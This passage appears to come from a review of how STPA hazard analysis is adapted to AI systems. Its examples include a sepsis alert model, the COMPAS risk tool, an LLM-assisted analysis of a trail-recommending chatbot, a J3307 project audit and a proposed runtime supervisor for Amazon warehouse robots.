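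The sepsis system shows why the wider boundary helps. It is meant to warn of an infection before a doctor suspects one, but medical records also reflect what doctors already suspected. If a doctor orders a blood test because a baby looks ill, a model trained on those records may learn to use the order as a sign of sepsis. Its warning would then come after the doctor's suspicion, not before. Rismani's team listed this as a hazard of the training data. An analyst can find it by asking how the hospital collected the data, even if no one can read the model.

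In step two, the role of the sepsis alert software depends on hospital policy. The software gives clinicians information if they are free to ignore its alerts, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act. An analyst who drew the control structure before the hospital introduced that requirement would have no UCA for a false alert that clinicians must obey.

Step three needed little change. In step four, Rismani's team added loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change the AI's abilities and the safeguards do not keep up. They call these scenarios unique to AI, which is an overstatement, because the catalyst at the Moerdijk chemical plant also changed over the years. But AI systems can change much faster, so reminding analysts to look for these scenarios is useful.

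PHASE treats opacity less carefully. Its guideline uses as a worked example COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The listed hazards include developers not understanding how the model makes its predictions and the judge misunderstanding a prediction. By the Handbook's definitions, these are flawed process models, which belong in step four. DeepSTPA's examples similarly mixed up causes and UCAs.

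The difference affects what an analyst would try to fix. A model could give harmful predictions even if it were easy to understand, and an opaque model could be accurate. If the analyst wrote the hazard as "the court relies on a wrong prediction", opacity would be one possible reason nobody noticed the mistake, along with poor data or a lack of feedback about earlier predictions.

Rismani, the lead author, carried out all three analyses, and her co-authors and outside experts checked them. The team also tried the guideline with graduate students. The researchers did not compare PHASE with ordinary STPA on the same system, so the study does not show which changes help analysts find more hazards. They acknowledge that the results depend on who does the analysis, and recommend comparing lists from several analysts with different backgrounds.

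### Safeguards around an unreliable model

PHASE recommends four to six losses and no more than ten. Hong and colleagues let the list grow much longer and used a language model to manage it. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails using information it fetches from a database. It has almost no protections beyond its written instructions and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards.

They treat the model as an unreliable component and do not try to explain its mistakes. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they identified 20 stakeholder groups for the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Finding hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

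In ordinary STPA, the analyst draws the existing control structure in step two. The trail app had so few controls that Hong and colleagues used this step to design new ones. For each hazard, they looked for ways to prevent it, make it less likely, stop it from leading to a loss or make the loss less severe. The language model helped produce 10 to 15 ideas per hazard, and people chose among them.

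Hong and colleagues then carried out steps three and four on the new design. In one unsafe control action, data scientists upgrade the language model without enough analysis, perhaps because they trust the new version and do not check how it works with the trail database. The analysis also showed that nobody had to look at the planned monitoring dashboard. Hong and colleagues recommend automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a person who checks with the operator every month.

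However, their choice of hazards shows a danger of such long lists. One of the 50 was that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Recommending a trail in hazardous conditions could get somebody killed, but Hong and colleagues chose to develop safeguards for three other hazards: poor personalisation, no central dashboard and no way to withdraw consent. The lack of a dashboard is also a missing safeguard, not a hazard as the Handbook defines it.

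A safeguard against dangerous trails could check each recommendation against official closures and weather warnings before the app shows it to the user. It would work without anyone knowing why the model chose the trail, but it would miss dangers that those sources don't cover, such as a collapsed bridge that nobody had reported.

Hong and colleagues present this as a position paper with one example. They expect developers to judge which hazards matter and warn that people without safety training may do a more superficial analysis. They did not test whether experts would have found hazards that the language model missed.

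### Scoring a project against J3307

Thomas and Young audited a project whose sponsors were unhappy with the results and had to decide whether to continue, change direction or pause. The auditors read the team's control structures, UCAs and scenarios, interviewed the people involved, and scored 70 items based on J3307 from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

Of the items that applied, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3. Two items did not apply. The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6%. Without the audit, the sponsors might have concluded that STPA does not work, although the project had barely tested it.

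The auditors blamed a lack of training, the lack of an experienced facilitator, and the absence of an implementation plan, which would have set out who took part and when others reviewed the work. They recommend two to five days of training and a facilitator for the first project. Their example of success is the pre-flight analysis of the XQ-58A, the uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. Thomas facilitates STPA projects, so he has an interest in this advice, but it is sensible for a method with so many rules.

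A good score against J3307 would show that a team had done the required work, but not that it had thought of every hazard.

### A proposed supervisor for warehouse robots

Amazon Robotics presented a plan for protecting people from AI-driven warehouse robots at the same March 2026 workshop as the audit. Negri (2026) describes it in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* as a proposed framework still in development. The robots carry goods at up to 2 metres per second in areas where people work. A neural network combines data from lidar and a depth camera to detect what is nearby, and a motion controller drives the robot.

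The analysis started from a basic design with no way to recognise unfamiliar inputs and only two safety responses, carrying on or making an emergency stop. It identified nine UCAs, including that the motion controller does not stop the robot when a person is within its braking distance. Negri also gives nine selected causes, most of which involve a flawed process model with no broken part:

- Workers wear yellow vests that do not match the training data.
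- The lighting changes over three months, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% without anyone noticing.
- Another robot passes and blocks the lidar for 67 milliseconds as a person steps into the blind spot.
- Fifty robots operate in a system designed for 20, and the delay in processing rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

With the longer delay, a robot at full speed travels 36 centimetres before it can react, up from about 4. An analyst can find a cause like this delay without examining the network's internals.

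Some of the unsafe control actions include their own causes, which the Handbook rules out. For example, the context for failing to stop is that a person is within braking distance and the AI either has a gap in its process model or is receiving unfamiliar inputs. The context should say only that a person is within braking distance.

Negri proposes placing a supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. It has three parts: a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, gradual changes and failing sensors; a predictor of what could happen next; and a decision engine that can change the robot's mode, slow it down or stop it. If the robot doesn't confirm a safety command within 10 milliseconds, the supervisor resends the command up to three times.

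One requirement is to slow the robot to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds of an unfamiliar input or a loss of sensor quality. This is useful when lighting changes gradually, but much less so when a worker in an unfamiliar vest steps out two metres ahead, because a robot at full speed would reach that person in one second. The robot's ordinary stop function is meant to react within 100 milliseconds, but it depends on the same network recognising the person.

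The monitor must also notice that something is wrong. TR 5469 warns that a classifier can be wrong and still report high confidence, so a monitor that relied on the network's confidence might miss the yellow vest. Another requirement is to detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios. If each scenario contained one hazard, the network could miss 1,000 and still pass.

According to Negri's slides, the new architecture satisfies all eight safety requirements, but the performance figures are targets. In March 2026, Amazon was still working on the analysis, design and simulation. It had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or a six-month trial with 120.
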